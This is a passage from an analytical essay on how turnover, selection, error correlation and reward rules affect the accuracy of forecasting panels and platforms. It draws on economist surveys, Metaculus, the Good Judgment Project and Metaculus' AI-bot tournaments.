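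In this case the panel settles at E, no better than the people it recruits. If equally talented people resigned but the panel dropped members by lot, it would settle 0.25σ below its recruits. Selection therefore raises the panel by 0.25σ, just enough to offset the resignations.

Evidence from ordinary employment suggests that δ can have either sign. Sturman, Trevor and colleagues (2003), in *Is It Worth It To Win The Talent War?*, cite several studies in which both low and high performers were more likely to leave than average ones. Mead and Sibbing (2012), in *Effects of Forced Distribution Rating Systems on Workforce Productivity and Potential*, repeated Scullen's simulation with resignations that depend on performance. They assumed that 38.5% of low performers leave each year, but only 11.5% of middling and 11% of high performers. They also assumed that the low and high groups are each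 a tenth of the workforce, so the average leaver rates about a third of a standard deviation below the mean. Such resignations help selection, and Mead and Sibbing found slightly larger gains than the earlier study. But they had also changed the firing rule, so the resignations may not fully explain the difference.

An employer can influence δ. Sturman and colleagues analyzed records of 5,143 staff whom a petrochemical company hired between 1983 and 1988. High performers were much more likely to stay if their pay grew faster, and low performers were more likely to leave if their pay grew more slowly. Because this was not an experiment, other differences between employees could explain part of the pattern. Volunteer forecasters don't have salaries to raise, and may leave for reasons unrelated to their accuracy.

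Selection can also drive people away, in which case c depends on s. In the experiment by Hata and colleagues, the visible 96% requirement made most workers leave. Of the 300 who could see their rating but had to reach only 70%, almost all kept working even if they fell below the mark, and many recovered to above 96%. The stricter rule therefore drove out people who might have done good work. Based on simulations, *A new hope for rank and yank* suggests that companies could compromise by putting poor performers on probation before dismissing them. This may keep some of the gain in workforce quality, and fewer people may quit because the system seems fairer.

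### Growing pools and weaker recruits

Growth has the same effect as turnover, because it raises the share of entrants even if nobody leaves. If a share x of the group leaves in a round and the group grows by a fraction g, entrants make up

r = 1 − (1 − x)/(1 + g)

of the new group. A pool that drops its worst tenth each round and loses nobody else has a plateau of 0.88σ if its size is constant. If it grows by 20% per round, r rises from 0.1 to 0.25 and the plateau falls to 0.29σ.

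Newcomers do less damage when they arrive in bursts than when the same number arrive steadily. Suppose 100 members stay and 100 people join every month, so that entrants are half the group. If nobody joins in one month and 200 join in the next, the entrants' share alternates between zero and two thirds, and averages only a third. *Evolution with Stochastic Fitness and Stochastic Migration* (Rice and Papadopoulos, 2009) proves a general version of this for animal populations, showing that immigration has less effect relative to selection when it is more variable. This doesn't help a panel with a fixed number of seats, but it might help an open forecasting platform.

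A more lasting problem is that recruits can get worse as a pool expands. Mead and Sibbing gave each vacancy five applicants and hired the one with the best score on an imperfect test. If the test correlates at 0.5 with true potential, the top scorer among five applicants is on average 0.58σ better than a typical applicant. If faster hiring leaves only two applicants per vacancy, the advantage falls to 0.28σ. That loss of 0.30σ is larger than the gain from selection in the middle row of the plateau table.

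If entrants keep getting worse by an amount d each round, the group's average eventually falls by d each round as well. Better selection keeps the group further above its latest recruits, but it can't stop the decline. If a panel has reached its plateau at r = 0.3 and each new round's entrants are 0.02σ weaker than the previous round's, the panel falls to the level of its original recruits after about 14 rounds. Selection contributes as much in the last of those rounds as in the first, but somebody who looks only at the panel's average would conclude that it had failed.

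### Converting half-lives into exit rates

Organizations often describe membership by a half-life, the time until half of a group has left. If the chance of leaving is the same every month, a half-life of h months corresponds to a monthly exit rate of

1 − 2^(−1/h)

For a period of k months, k/h replaces 1/h. A half-life of six months means a monthly departure rate of 10.9%. Dividing 50% by 6 gives 8.3%, which is too low because each month's departures come from a smaller group.

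The table applies this to people who leave by choice. The last column assumes that the firm also drops its lowest-scoring tenth every quarter, before that quarter's resignations, and that ρ is still 0.5.

| Half-life | Monthly exit rate | Quarterly exit rate | Plateau above entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.6% | 50.0% | 0.08σ |
| 6 months | 10.9% | 29.3% | 0.17σ |
| 12 months | 5.6% | 15.9% | 0.30σ |
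| 24 months | 2.8% | 8.3% | 0.46σ |

The same method works if the recorded fraction is different. When 40% of a group remains after 12 months, the monthly exit rate is 1 − 0.4^(1/12), or 7.4%, and the half-life is about nine months.

Exit rates are rarely constant, however, because newcomers often leave sooner than established members. Suppose half of all recruits leave in their first month and the rest then leave at 2% a month. The half-life of a recruit is one month, but a panel of mostly established members turns over far more slowly than that implies. The relevant figure for r is the share of current members who leave in a period, which a half-life measured on new sign-ups can greatly exaggerate.

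### Reading a flat record

The formula also shows how quickly evidence of selection disappears from a group's record. With r = 0.3, a panel that starts at its entrants' level covers 88% of the distance to its plateau in six rounds. A record that begins after that can show at most 0.03σ of improvement, however long it runs. If the firm began dropping members at random while keeping turnover the same, the gain would disappear as quickly as it built up, with half of it gone in two quarters.

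In a small panel, luck in recruitment can hide even these larger movements. The average skill of 20 people drawn at random from the same source has a standard deviation of σ/√20, or 0.22σ. That is about as much as selection adds at r = 0.3, so a few unusually weak or strong recruits can mask its effect. In a pool of 2,000, the standard deviation is only 0.02σ, so an operator with a pool that large could learn much more from a neutral comparison than the firm could from one extra panel.

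A firm that cannot afford a second panel can still apply Melitz and Polanec's decomposition to its own records to see whether recruits, resignations or dismissals moved the average. It must first allow for regression to the mean. If the 26-point gap between the stayers and the two dismissed members were only a gap in scores, and those scores had a reliability of 0.25, the dismissals would have added about 0.7 points to the panel's average instead of 2.6.

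## Why better members do not always give a better aggregate

The plateau formula describes the average skill of the panel's members, but the firm acts on their median forecast. Premise 4 is that raising average skill also improves the median. It usually does, but often by much less than the gain in skill would suggest, and sometimes the median gets worse.

### Shared errors

How much of the members' error cancels out depends on how much of it they share. Suppose a group has n members whose errors all have variance v. Each pair of members has an error correlation κ, which measures how far they tend to be wrong in the same direction on the same question. They may also have a shared bias b, a tendency to aim too high or too low on every question. The variance of their average error is the sum of n variances of v and n(n − 1) covariances of κv, divided by n². Adding the square of the bias gives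 the expected squared error of their average:

expected squared error = b² + v(κ + (1 − κ)/n)

With n = 50, v = 1, κ = 0.3 and no bias, averaging reduces the expected squared error from 1 for a single member to 0.314 for the group. Adding more similar people could not reduce it below 0.3.

Suppose selection cuts v by 10%, but the remaining members rely on similar methods, so κ rises to 0.36. The error becomes 0.9 × (0.36 + 0.64/50), or about 0.336. The group's error is now 7% higher, even though its typical member is more accurate. Any κ above about 0.34 would have cancelled the gain from selection.

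κ can also rise when the group improves. Each member's error has a part shared by all members, with variance κv, and a part unique to her, with variance (1 − κ)v. If the firm only removes careless people, it might reduce the individual part from 0.7 to 0.6 and leave the shared part at 0.3. Then v again falls to 0.9 and κ rises to 0.33, but the group's error still falls slightly, to 0.312. A manager should therefore watch the product κv, which stayed at 0.3 here but grew to 0.324 in the group that got worse.

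Even in this harmless case, improving the members by 10% improved the group by less than 1%, because averaging had already removed nearly all the individual noise. A forecaster improves her own score as much by avoiding a careless slip as by avoiding a mistake that everybody else makes, but in a panel of 50, only the shared mistake makes the group's forecast much worse.

Professional economists often err in the same direction. *Wisdom of crowds* (Reia and Fontanari, 2020) examined 8,650 sets of forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. The average forecast was closer to the truth than most of the individual forecasts in 66.8% of cases, and closer than all of them in 1.7%. Reia and Fontanari then replaced the economists with simulated forecasters who disagreed just as much but whose errors scattered evenly around the truth. The average of the simulated forecasts was closer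 to the truth than most of the individual ones in 99.8% of cases.

Comparisons on single questions understate how good the average is, because different individuals beat it each time. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* covered 1,000 questions and found that the crowd's answer ranked near the 65th percentile of individual answers but was more consistent than even the best individuals.

### The diversity identity

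A simple identity connects the members' errors to the group's error on any one question:

crowd's squared error = members' average squared error − diversity

Diversity here is the variance of the members' answers around their own average. The identity also holds for Brier scores if the aggregate is the mean forecast. Suppose three forecasters give an event probabilities of 50%, 70% and 90%, and it happens. Their average Brier score is 0.117 and their diversity is 0.027. The mean forecast of 70% scores the difference, 0.090.

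Adding diversity does not always improve a group, because the two terms on the right can't vary independently. If the forecaster at 50% had said 10% instead, diversity would have more than quadrupled to 0.116. But the members' average score would have risen by a larger amount, to 0.303, and the mean forecast would have scored 0.188, about twice as bad as before.

In forecasts of US output from 1968 to 2019, Reia and Fontanari found that greater diversity was associated with larger crowd errors. The correlation was 0.31 for the current quarter and 0.14 for forecasts a year ahead. Hard questions probably increase both disagreement and error, and simulated unbiased forecasters produced a similar correlation, so this doesn't show that diversity does harm.

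The identity guarantees that the crowd's squared error is no larger than its members' average squared error, but it doesn't guarantee that the crowd beats most of them. In one round of the survey, about 85% of the 39 economists beat the average forecast because four others were wildly wrong. To find out whether replacing a member helped, the firm has to calculate the group's error with and without the change.

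### The best few against everyone

In a forum post, a Metaculus employee compared a few accomplished forecasters with the whole crowd on the platform's past yes-or-no questions. For each question, the employee ranked users by the reputation they had earned before it opened, then recalculated the crowd's forecast using only the best 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 of those who took part. Every version used Metaculus' usual recency-weighted median. There were 1,033 questions with at least 50 forecasters, 507 with at least 100 and 175 with at least 200, but only 27 with at least 600.

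The best forecasters never clearly beat the full crowd, and on questions with at least 100 participants they did worse on average. The top five did worse even than the rest of the crowd. The top 20 or 30 beat the rest of the crowd on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters, but not on larger ones.

Choosing forecasters by reputation still helped. Randomly chosen groups of the same size did much worse than the best forecasters, and the crowd always did worse without its top members. But shrinking the group did more harm than choosing better members could make up for.

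The employee also removed the 5 to 30 users with the lowest reputations, which is closer to what the firm does each quarter. This made the crowd's forecast slightly worse on average. New users started with a reputation of −0.5, where the average result for a question was zero, so the filter may mostly have removed entrants. Entrants' forecasts may be poor on their own and still add something the established users lack. A firm that gives recruits a low provisional rating could make the same mistake by dropping people it knows little about before those it knows to be mediocre.

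The best results mostly came from the track-record forecast that Metaculus has since retired. It gave better forecasters more weight without discarding the others, and it pushed the combined probability toward 0% or 100%, an adjustment called extremizing. Because it changed several things at once, its success doesn't show how much the weighting contributed.

The data are historical and come from one platform, and the employee disclosed the conflict of interest. Nobody had asked the top users to work as a select group, and they might have put in more effort with pay or an official title.

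### Where small elites did better

*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) found a clear advantage for small elite crowds. The study used 136 questions from the last season of the Good Judgment Project, whose superforecasters came from the top 2% of each group. Among both the superforecasters and the larger crowds of other volunteers, some people traded in a play-money prediction market and others gave probabilities in teams. The Brier scores in the table run from 0 to 2, twice the scale used so far, so answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would score 0.5.

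| System | Elite crowd | Larger crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.173 (122 people) | 0.215 (404 people) |
| Team forecasts, weighted and extremized | 0.156 (139 people) | 0.203 (430 people) |
| Team forecasts, plain average | 0.166 | 0.228 |

A plain average of the elite forecasts beat the most elaborate combination of the others, even though that combination gave its most accurate forecaster about 16 times the weight of a typical one. The choice of crowd mattered more than the choice between a market and team forecasts, which showed no statistically significant difference. The elite crowds were better at telling events that would happen from those that would not, but they had no general advantage in calibration (how closely their probabilities matched the frequency of events).

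Elite teamwork can't explain the whole gap, because traders in the market worked alone and 100 of the 122 elite traders had not been in the elite teams the season before. But the superforecasters knew they had been chosen, and the project invited them to workshops with travel expenses paid, so extra motivation may explain part of the gap. Two of the researchers, Mellers and Tetlock, also founded a company that sells forecasting services, as a reader notes in a comment on the economist Robin Hanson's essay *Elite-Only Financial Markets*.

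Earlier evidence for small groups comes from Mannes, Soll and Larrick, who published simulations and an analysis of 90 existing data sets in 2014. Olsson and Loveday (2015) report in *A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods* that the three researchers found accuracy peaked at between about 5 and 13 members and advised people to "take the top five". *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from the Fuqua School of Business, describes one of their tests, on the US economists' survey. Soll and his colleagues ranked the economists by their accuracy over the previous five quarters. The average of the ten best was more accurate than the average of the whole panel, and adding more people to the ten made their average less accurate.

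### What could reconcile the results

The error formula shows how good a select group must be to make up for its small size. The table gives the reduction in v that a small select group needs to match a crowd of 100, assuming no shared bias and the same error correlation in both groups.

| Members chosen | Reduction needed if κ = 0.1 | Reduction needed if κ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61% | 30% |
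| 10 | 43% | 17% |
| 20 | 25% | 8% |
| 30 | 16% | 5% |

When errors are strongly correlated, a large crowd has little advantage, and a few good members can beat it. This probably helps small groups of economists, because economists follow much the same data. On an open platform with more varied users, the correlation κ may be lower, and five people would then have to be far better than everyone else to beat the crowd.

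The Good Judgment Project could also be strict and still select a sizable group, because its pool had one to three thousand people per season. By the last season, the elite numbered 261. On a Metaculus question with 200 forecasters, a 2% cutoff leaves only four. Selecting 30 of a question's 50 participants leaves enough people for errors to cancel, but they make up more than half the crowd, so they can't be much better than average.

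Small samples of the project's elite also did well, so size alone doesn't determine which aggregate is better. When Atanasov and colleagues combined only two of the ten elite teams, or 24 to 28 people, the plain average scored 0.176 instead of 0.166. Each of the ten pairs they tried still beat the weighted forecast of the larger crowd.

The elite were also chosen based on their scores across many questions. The first three seasons had 85, 114 and 147 resolved questions, and forecasters received an imputed score for any they skipped. Metaculus users, by contrast, chose their own questions, and their reputations depended on participation as well as accuracy. If the ranking is noisy, the top five will include several people who were merely lucky or active.

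Stale forecasts are another likely cause. Elite forecasters in the project answered more than 70% of the questions and made over five forecasts on each. A top Metaculus user, by contrast, might forecast once on a question that stayed open for two years, while new arrivals kept the full crowd's median up to date. The Metaculus employee suspected that this explained a sizable part of the result.

The two analyses compared their best forecasters with different crowds. The full Metaculus crowd included its best members, but the project's larger crowds excluded the superforecasters, and 62% of their members had joined that season. The superforecasters' lead therefore partly reflects the advantage of tested members over new ones. It doesn't show that removing everybody else from a mixed crowd would have improved that crowd's forecast. The top 20 or 30 Metaculus users also beat the rest of their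 crowd on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters, so the two sets of results conflict less than they first appear to.

The firm can't simply copy the project. The top 2% of 20 people is less than one person, and Hanson notes that the result applies to a manager with roughly 1,300 participants, 150 questions and four years. Another of his readers observes that an organization needs an open crowd to find the elite. Elite members also leave, so an organization that closed its open crowd after choosing them would lose its source of replacements.

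### Why a simple average is hard to beat

A weighted average can do worse than a simple one because the weights have to be estimated from past scores, and luck in those scores produces bad weights. In theory, weighting should do at least as well, since equal weights are always an option. Forecasters call the frequent success of the simple average the forecast combination puzzle. Olsson and Loveday cite a 2013 study of the European Central Bank's survey, in which Genre, Kenny, Meyler and Timmermann found that no method consistently beat the others across all variables and time horizons. The simple average outperformed many alternatives for growth and unemployment, but not for inflation.

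Huang, Broomell and Golman, in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, recommend weighting people by skill when their accuracy is known and stable. Turnover undermines both conditions, because new members have no track record and the group's error correlations change whenever its membership changes.

Olsson and Loveday tested ten ways of choosing a smaller group from the US and European surveys. They ran 30 trials with different regions, economic variables, forecast horizons and periods between 1999 and 2013. The table shows five of the methods. A ratio below 1 means the chosen group had a smaller squared error than the whole panel.

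| Method | Average error ratio | Trials won against the whole panel |
|---|---|---|
| Best individuals over the full record | 1.01 | 73% |
| Best individuals over the past year | 0.84 | 87% |
| Everyone who improved the panel's forecast, equal weights | 0.89 | 90% |
| Top contributors, weighted by contribution | 1.22 | 80% |
| Removing members one at a time to reduce the group's error | 0.74 | 90% |

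The most successful method starts with everyone and repeatedly removes the member whose removal most reduces the group's error, until no removal helps. It kept about ten people on average, from panels that averaged 40. Because it reassesses everyone after each removal, it can keep a mediocre forecaster whose errors offset other people's and drop a good one whose forecasts duplicate a colleague's. The firm's quarterly removals can't do this because they depend on each member's score separately.

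The weighted method did worst on average because it sometimes failed badly. It based each person's weight on the size of their contribution in a single quarter, and Olsson and Loveday suspect that such a short record gives unreliable weights. Rankings based on the full record also did poorly, perhaps because the economists who do well in calm periods often differ from those who do well in volatile ones.

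These gains may be larger than a real organization could achieve. Olsson and Loveday kept only economists who had never missed four surveys in a row and filled the remaining gaps with estimates, which removed much of the turnover. Most of their methods also relied on errors from the previous quarter's forecasts. If those forecasts were for growth over a whole year that hadn't ended, nobody could have known the errors in time to use them.

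### Rewards that make people alike

Even if a group never removes anybody, its reward rule can make the members alike. Mann and Helbing (2016), in *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence*, modeled a large population that predicts yes-or-no outcomes by voting. Each outcome depends on many independent factors, some more important than others:

outcome = sign of Σ βᵢxᵢ

Each factor xᵢ is +1 or −1, and βᵢ is its importance. Each person watches one factor and votes according to its sign. People who earn less gradually switch to the factors watched by those who earn more. This is selection by copying, in which ways of judging spread while the people stay the same.

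In an invented example, one factor has an importance of 2 and three others have an importance of 1 each. The main factor points to the right answer 87.5% of the time, and each minor factor does so 62.5% of the time. If 20 people divide in proportion to importance, with eight using the main factor and four using each minor one, the majority is always right, although the average member is right only 72.5% of the time. If members are rewarded only for being right, everyone eventually switches to the main factor. The average member's accuracy then rises to 87.5%, while the group's falls from 100% to 87.5%.

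Mann and Helbing compared three reward rules in simulations with up to 10,000 factors:

- Under binary rewards, everyone who is right earns the same amount. Almost everybody ended up watching the single most important factor.
- Under market rewards, those who are right share a fixed prize, so each earns more when few others are right. People spread out, but only over the most important tenth of the factors. With 10,000 factors the group was right about 65% of the time, compared with about 80% when people spread evenly over all of them.
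- Under minority rewards, which Mann and Helbing propose, people earn something only if they are right when fewer than half of the others are. Attention settled in proportion to each factor's importance, and the group was right nearly 100% of the time.

Minority rewards work because people can earn them when the majority is wrong. In the invented case, if everyone watches the main factor, they earn nothing even when they are right. Anyone who switches to a minor factor earns a reward in the one case out of eight where the main factor points to the wrong answer. People keep switching until the majority stops making mistakes.

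In that ideal state, nobody can be right in a minority, so nobody earns anything. A firm that relied on this rule alone would pay its forecasters less as the group improved, and might lose them. Real forecasters, unlike those in the model, can also misreport. Someone who agrees with the majority gains nothing by saying so and might pretend to disagree in the hope of being right by luck, whereas the Brier score rewards honesty.

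In the model, members also have equal ability, and nobody joins or leaves. It therefore isolates the danger of uniformity but does not show how large that danger is on a real panel, where some members are worse than others. Similar caution applies to the market result, because real traders can consult many sources and stake more when they are confident.

A milder rule would keep the reward for accuracy and add a small bonus for being right when others are wrong. *Optimising collective accuracy among rational individuals in sequential decision-making with competition* (2022) studies this combination in a model where people decide one after another. A little competition typically made the group more accurate than rewards for accuracy alone, and the exact amount mattered little unless the decision was very difficult. An organization that doesn't know the best amount could start with a small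 bonus and raise it as long as the aggregate judgment keeps improving.

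## Forecasting surveys and platforms with changing membership

Surveys of professional economists keep every participant's forecasts for decades, including those of people who have left, which makes them useful for studying how turnover affects a group's judgment. Open platforms have more members and much higher turnover, but they publish less about who joins and leaves.

### Joiners and leavers in the US survey

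The US Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected forecasts every quarter since 1968. Clements (2021), in *Do survey joiners and leavers differ from regular participants?*, studied the 96 surveys from 1991 to 2014. On average, 39.3 people responded to each survey, 1.4 of them for the first time and 1.4 for the last time, so r is about 0.036 per quarter and the panel's half-life is nearly five years. If the firm had a resignation rate this low and dropped its worst tenth every quarter, the plateau formula would put it roughly 0.64σ above its recruits, compared with 0.17σ at a half-life of six months.

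Clements measured how joiners differ from experienced members with a regression:

error = αₜ + β × d + noise

The error is one person's score in one survey, and lower is better. The term αₜ measures how hard that survey was for everyone, and d is 1 if it was the person's first survey and 0 otherwise. So β is the average amount by which joiners' errors exceed those of experienced members answering the same survey. Without αₜ the comparison would be unfair, because joiners arrive in waves, and those who joined in a calm year would look skilled. Clements then did the same for leavers, with d marking a person's last survey. Because there were so few joiners and leavers, he also reshuffled the scores within each survey 1,000 times to see how large a β chance alone would produce.

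Respondents forecast growth and inflation as single numbers, which Clements scored by squared error. They also give histograms, which assign probabilities to ranges of growth or inflation. He scored these with a rule that penalizes probability more heavily the further it lies from the actual outcome. The table's histogram rows average his separate estimates for the four quarters of the year.

| Forecast | Typical error | Joiners' extra error | Leavers' extra error |
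|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, current quarter | 0.17 | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| Growth, a year ahead | 0.32 | −0.01 | +0.06 |
| Inflation, current quarter | 0.09 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Inflation, a year ahead | 0.11 | +0.02 | −0.01 |
| Growth histogram | 0.31 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Inflation histogram | 0.22 | +0.07 | +0.09 |

Leavers were clearly worse at single-figure growth forecasts and, in three of the four quarters, at inflation histograms. Joiners' inflation histograms were somewhat worse in their first survey. The evidence that joiners did worse became much stronger when Clements assumed that newcomers learn gradually, for instance that their disadvantage halves with each forecast. Under that assumption, joiners were also worse at single-figure inflation forecasts, but they were never clearly worse at forecasting growth.

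He then added a separate term for each individual, so that β compares a person's first or last forecasts with her forecasts at other times. The leavers' disadvantage on inflation histograms disappeared, and the joiners' became borderline. Leavers' forecasts of current-quarter growth were still worse, though this result weakened in another version that let each person's errors persist from one survey to the next. Joiners' first forecasts of current-quarter growth were better than their later ones.

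The first version compares leavers with other members, which is necessary to learn whether the panel loses weaker people than it keeps. The second shows whether people get worse just before they leave. Together they suggest that people who left were weaker at inflation histograms all along, whereas their growth forecasts got worse shortly before they left, perhaps because people who plan to leave make less effort. Clements warns that with so few joiners, it is hard to separate the effect of joining from differences between individuals.

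For inflation histograms, where both groups did worst, departures reduced the panel's average error by about 0.036 × 0.09, or 0.0033 per quarter, while arrivals raised it by about 0.0026. The net reduction of 0.0007 is 0.3% of the typical error, so turnover had little net effect.

This doesn't show that turnover would be harmless in a panel that selects its members for accuracy. A plain average of the survey weights every respondent equally, and Clements doubts that inaccuracy drives people out, partly because respondents are anonymous. The survey therefore resembles a panel without selection, where joiners and established members should be about equally good. The same joiners would be weaker than the members of a panel that had been dropping weak forecasters for years.

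### When the consensus moves and nobody has changed their mind

Turnover can also change a group's combined forecast when the people who join and leave are equally skilled. Suppose five economists forecast inflation of 1.8%, 2.0%, 2.2%, 2.4% and 3.6%, which average 2.4%. Next quarter the economist who forecast 3.6% doesn't respond, a newcomer forecasts 2.1%, and the other four repeat their forecasts. The average falls to 2.1%, and a central bank might conclude that people now expect lower inflation.

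Clements reports that Engelberg, Manski and Williams argued in 2011 that users of a survey can safely ignore changes in the panel only if the organizers recruit at random from a stable population and people's decisions to respond are unrelated to what they expect. They point out that no evidence supports either condition.

Engelberg and his colleagues recommend following a fixed panel. The four economists who responded both times averaged 2.1% in each quarter, so their average forecast did not change. To avoid discarding the other two, they also suggest keeping everyone who responded at least once and assuming that each missing change falls within the range of the observed changes. If the four revised their forecasts by between −0.1 and +0.1 points and the revisions cancelled out, the average change among all six would lie between −0.03 and +0.03 points, much smaller than the apparent fall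 of 0.3 points.

Clements objects that this method treats a first-time respondent the same as a regular who skipped a round. The assumed range may also be too narrow if newcomers think differently. A fixed panel shows only how opinions changed, so an organization can't use it to learn whether its recruits made the forecast more accurate.

### Carrying absent forecasters

Participants often skip rounds of the European Central Bank's survey, where Rich and Tracy found systematic differences between forecasters. More than 130 people or institutions have taken part since it began, more than half of them irregularly. In *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation*, Johnson, Luciani and colleagues (2026) propose a way to combine their forecasts of year-ahead inflation without false jumps when participants change.

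The usual approach is to drop absent members and scale up the other weights until they add up to one. Suppose forecasters A and B each have a weight of one half and both usually expect inflation of about 2%. This quarter A forecasts 3% and B is absent. After rescaling, A has all the weight and the combined forecast is 3%. If B had taken part and forecast 2%, the combined forecast would have been 2.5%. The combined distribution also becomes narrower, because it no longer includes any disagreement between A and B. The outlook then seems more certain even though the central bank has less information. Reusing B's last forecast avoids the jump but ignores everything that has happened since she made it.

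Johnson and colleagues keep every forecaster in the model permanently. When someone is absent, the model treats her forecast as an unknown that the other forecasts help to predict:

1. The model combines forecasts with a linear rule, inflation = θ₀ + Σθⱼxⱼ + noise. Here xⱼ is forecaster j's view of inflation and θⱼ is her weight, which the model updates as results come in.
2. If B is absent, the model estimates her view from A's. When both average 2% and vary equally, and their forecasts have a correlation of c, the estimate is 2 + c × (A's forecast − 2). With c = 0.9 and A at 3%, that is 2.9%.
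3. The model uses this estimate in B's place, which gives a combined forecast of 2.95%. In effect A's weight has risen from 0.5 to 0.95, and the constant θ₀ has absorbed the rest of B's influence. With c = 0.2, A's weight would rise only to 0.6, and the combined forecast would be 2.6%.
4. The model widens the combined distribution, because it has only a guess at what B thinks.

When a forecaster joins or returns, the model does the reverse by giving her a starting weight (zero, an equal share or her previous weight) and adjusting the weights of members whose forecasts tend to move with hers. She can then change the combined forecast only through what she predicts, not merely by arriving.

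Johnson and colleagues tested their model on the 16 forecasters with the most complete records. They used 42 quarters to set up the model and the next 57 to compare methods. The model's typical error (root mean squared error) was 7% to 8% smaller than that of a plain average of whoever had responded. On geometric average, it also assigned about 1.8 times as much probability density to the inflation rate that occurred. Most of the improvement came during the pandemic and the inflation surge that followed, and the model lagged behind the plain average for part of the earlier period.

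Filling gaps with each person's last forecast raised the error by 3% compared with the plain average, and filling them with each person's past average raised it by 5%. Weighting people by their recent accuracy, which is a form of selection, brought no clear benefit either. Its error was 13% higher than the plain average's in the paper's main results, but about the same in the supplement.

It is unclear how much of the gain comes from how the model treats absent members. When Johnson and colleagues set the assumed correlation between forecasters to zero, the model could no longer estimate absent members' views from the others' forecasts. Its typical error then rose to between 13% and 16% above that of the plain average, so these estimates seem to matter for the central forecast. But the gain in probability density hardly shrank. Much of that gain may come from other features of the model,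 such as the constant θ₀, which can correct a bias shared by all the forecasters. With 20 forecasters instead of 16, typical error improved by only 2% to 4%.

The plateau formula leaves out this problem with turnover. It treats replacing a member with an equally good one as harmless, but someone who acts on every change in the combined forecast may react to one that only reflects a change in who responded.

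### Open platforms

Most people who try an open forecasting site soon stop. PredictionBook let people record predictions and judge the outcomes themselves. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* analyzes 47,548 predictions by 1,846 of its users.

| Predictions made | Users | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 615 | 0.245 |
| 2–4 | 545 | 0.228 |
| 5–10 | 258 | 0.212 |
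| 11–25 | 182 | 0.190 |
| 26–100 | 170 | 0.167 |
| More than 100 | 76 | 0.153 |

Users who made fewer than five predictions were 63% of the total but made only about 4% of the predictions. The 76 most active users made 68%. A replacement share calculated from a list of accounts would therefore greatly exaggerate newcomers' influence on such a site.

Active users may have scored better because they had practiced, or because weaker forecasters quit early. Users with more than 100 predictions did no better on their last 50 than on their first 50, which suggests the second explanation. Early departures by weaker forecasters would raise the average of those who remain without anyone selecting them. But active users may have moved on to harder questions, which would hide any learning, or they may have scored better because they picked easier questions than casual users did.

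*AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 Metaculus analyses, reports participation in three successive Metaculus Cups, which are open forecasting tournaments lasting a few months. The Cups attracted 551, 539 and 1,130 entrants, of whom 51, 42 and 54 forecast on more than three quarters of the questions. The number of entrants roughly doubled in the third Cup, while the number of these regular forecasters hardly changed. The available figures cover each tournament separately, so they don't show whether the regulars were the same people each time.

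Trends in accuracy over the years are also hard to interpret. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* covers 1,374 yes-or-no questions resolved by March 2023. The crowd's Brier scores were slightly better on more recent questions, with a correlation of −0.143 between score and publication year. Publication year therefore accounts for about 2% of the variation in scores between questions, and the trend needn't mean that the forecasters had improved.

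One reason is that the mix of questions changes. The crowd averaged 0.151 overall but 0.230 on questions about AI, which made up about 2% of the resolved questions. If AI questions had made up 20%, the overall average would have worsened to about 0.165 even if nobody's forecasts had become less accurate.

Scores also depend on how long before resolution the forecasts were made. On Metaculus' own track-record page, the crowd scored 0.126 when averaged over the whole time that questions were open, and 0.092 for its final forecasts. A recent year's results also leave out its long-range questions, which haven't resolved yet. It isn't obvious which way this biases the record. On PredictionBook, forecasts made more than five years ahead scored 0.140, better than the 0.162 for those made less than a year ahead. The long-range questions were probably easier, since forecasts on any given question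 tend to improve as its deadline approaches.

A growing platform also gets more forecasters per question. On Metaculus, questions with more forecasters had slightly better scores, with a correlation of −0.08. Individual errors cancel out more in larger crowds, so growth can improve the aggregate forecast even if the average newcomer is no better than existing forecasters.

Comparing two aggregates on the same questions avoids most of these problems. Metaculus's track-record forecast, since retired, scored 0.120 overall, against 0.126 for the ordinary median. The gap was much larger on questions about AI, 0.168 against 0.237, though there were only a few dozen of them. Selection by weighting therefore probably still helped on a platform that anyone could join or leave. The comparison overstates the benefit, because Metaculus also extremized the weighted forecast.

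To measure how turnover affected a platform's accuracy, an analyst would have to split the change in accuracy between stayers, entrants and leavers, as Melitz and Polanec do for industries. No platform appears to have published such a split or figures on how long members stay. That includes Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site from the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project. The work seems feasible, since Metaculus gives researchers user-level data on request, according to a comment on the PredictionBook analysis. But the accuracy of a median forecast can't be found by adding up members' scores, so the analyst would have to recompute the median with and without each group on comparable questions.

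### AI forecasters as entrants

Many of the newest forecasters are AI systems. Metaculus runs a series of tournaments for these bots, now called FutureEval. A team of ten Pro Forecasters answers some of the same questions. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions and the Pros on 99 of them. Metaculus chose the ten best bots using only the questions that the Pros had not answered, then compared the bot team's combined forecasts with the Pro team's on the shared questions. The table shows the bot team's average score per question in each season, as listed in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A negative score means the Pros were more accurate.

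| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Neither of the last two gaps is statistically significant. Individually, four of the ten Pros still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. The standard of entrants has also risen. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which use the same prompt with different language models. In every earlier tournament, at least one of them reached the top ten, but none did in spring 2026.

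These tournaments also test selection under heavy turnover. The field grew from 173 bots in the spring to 274 in the summer, so even if every spring bot returned, about 37% of the summer field was new. Yet the best ten bots matched the Pros, while a team of all 274 scored −12.1. The full field includes the same newcomers, so it is a rough neutral comparison, and the gap of about 12 points suggests that selection helped a lot. The two teams also differ in size, so ten bots drawn at random would be a better comparison.

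Turnover probably does little harm here because every bot can answer hundreds of questions within months. In the spring, the organizers could judge even a new bot on about 200 questions before using its forecasts against the Pros. A human volunteer who answers 14 questions in a season would need years to answer that many.

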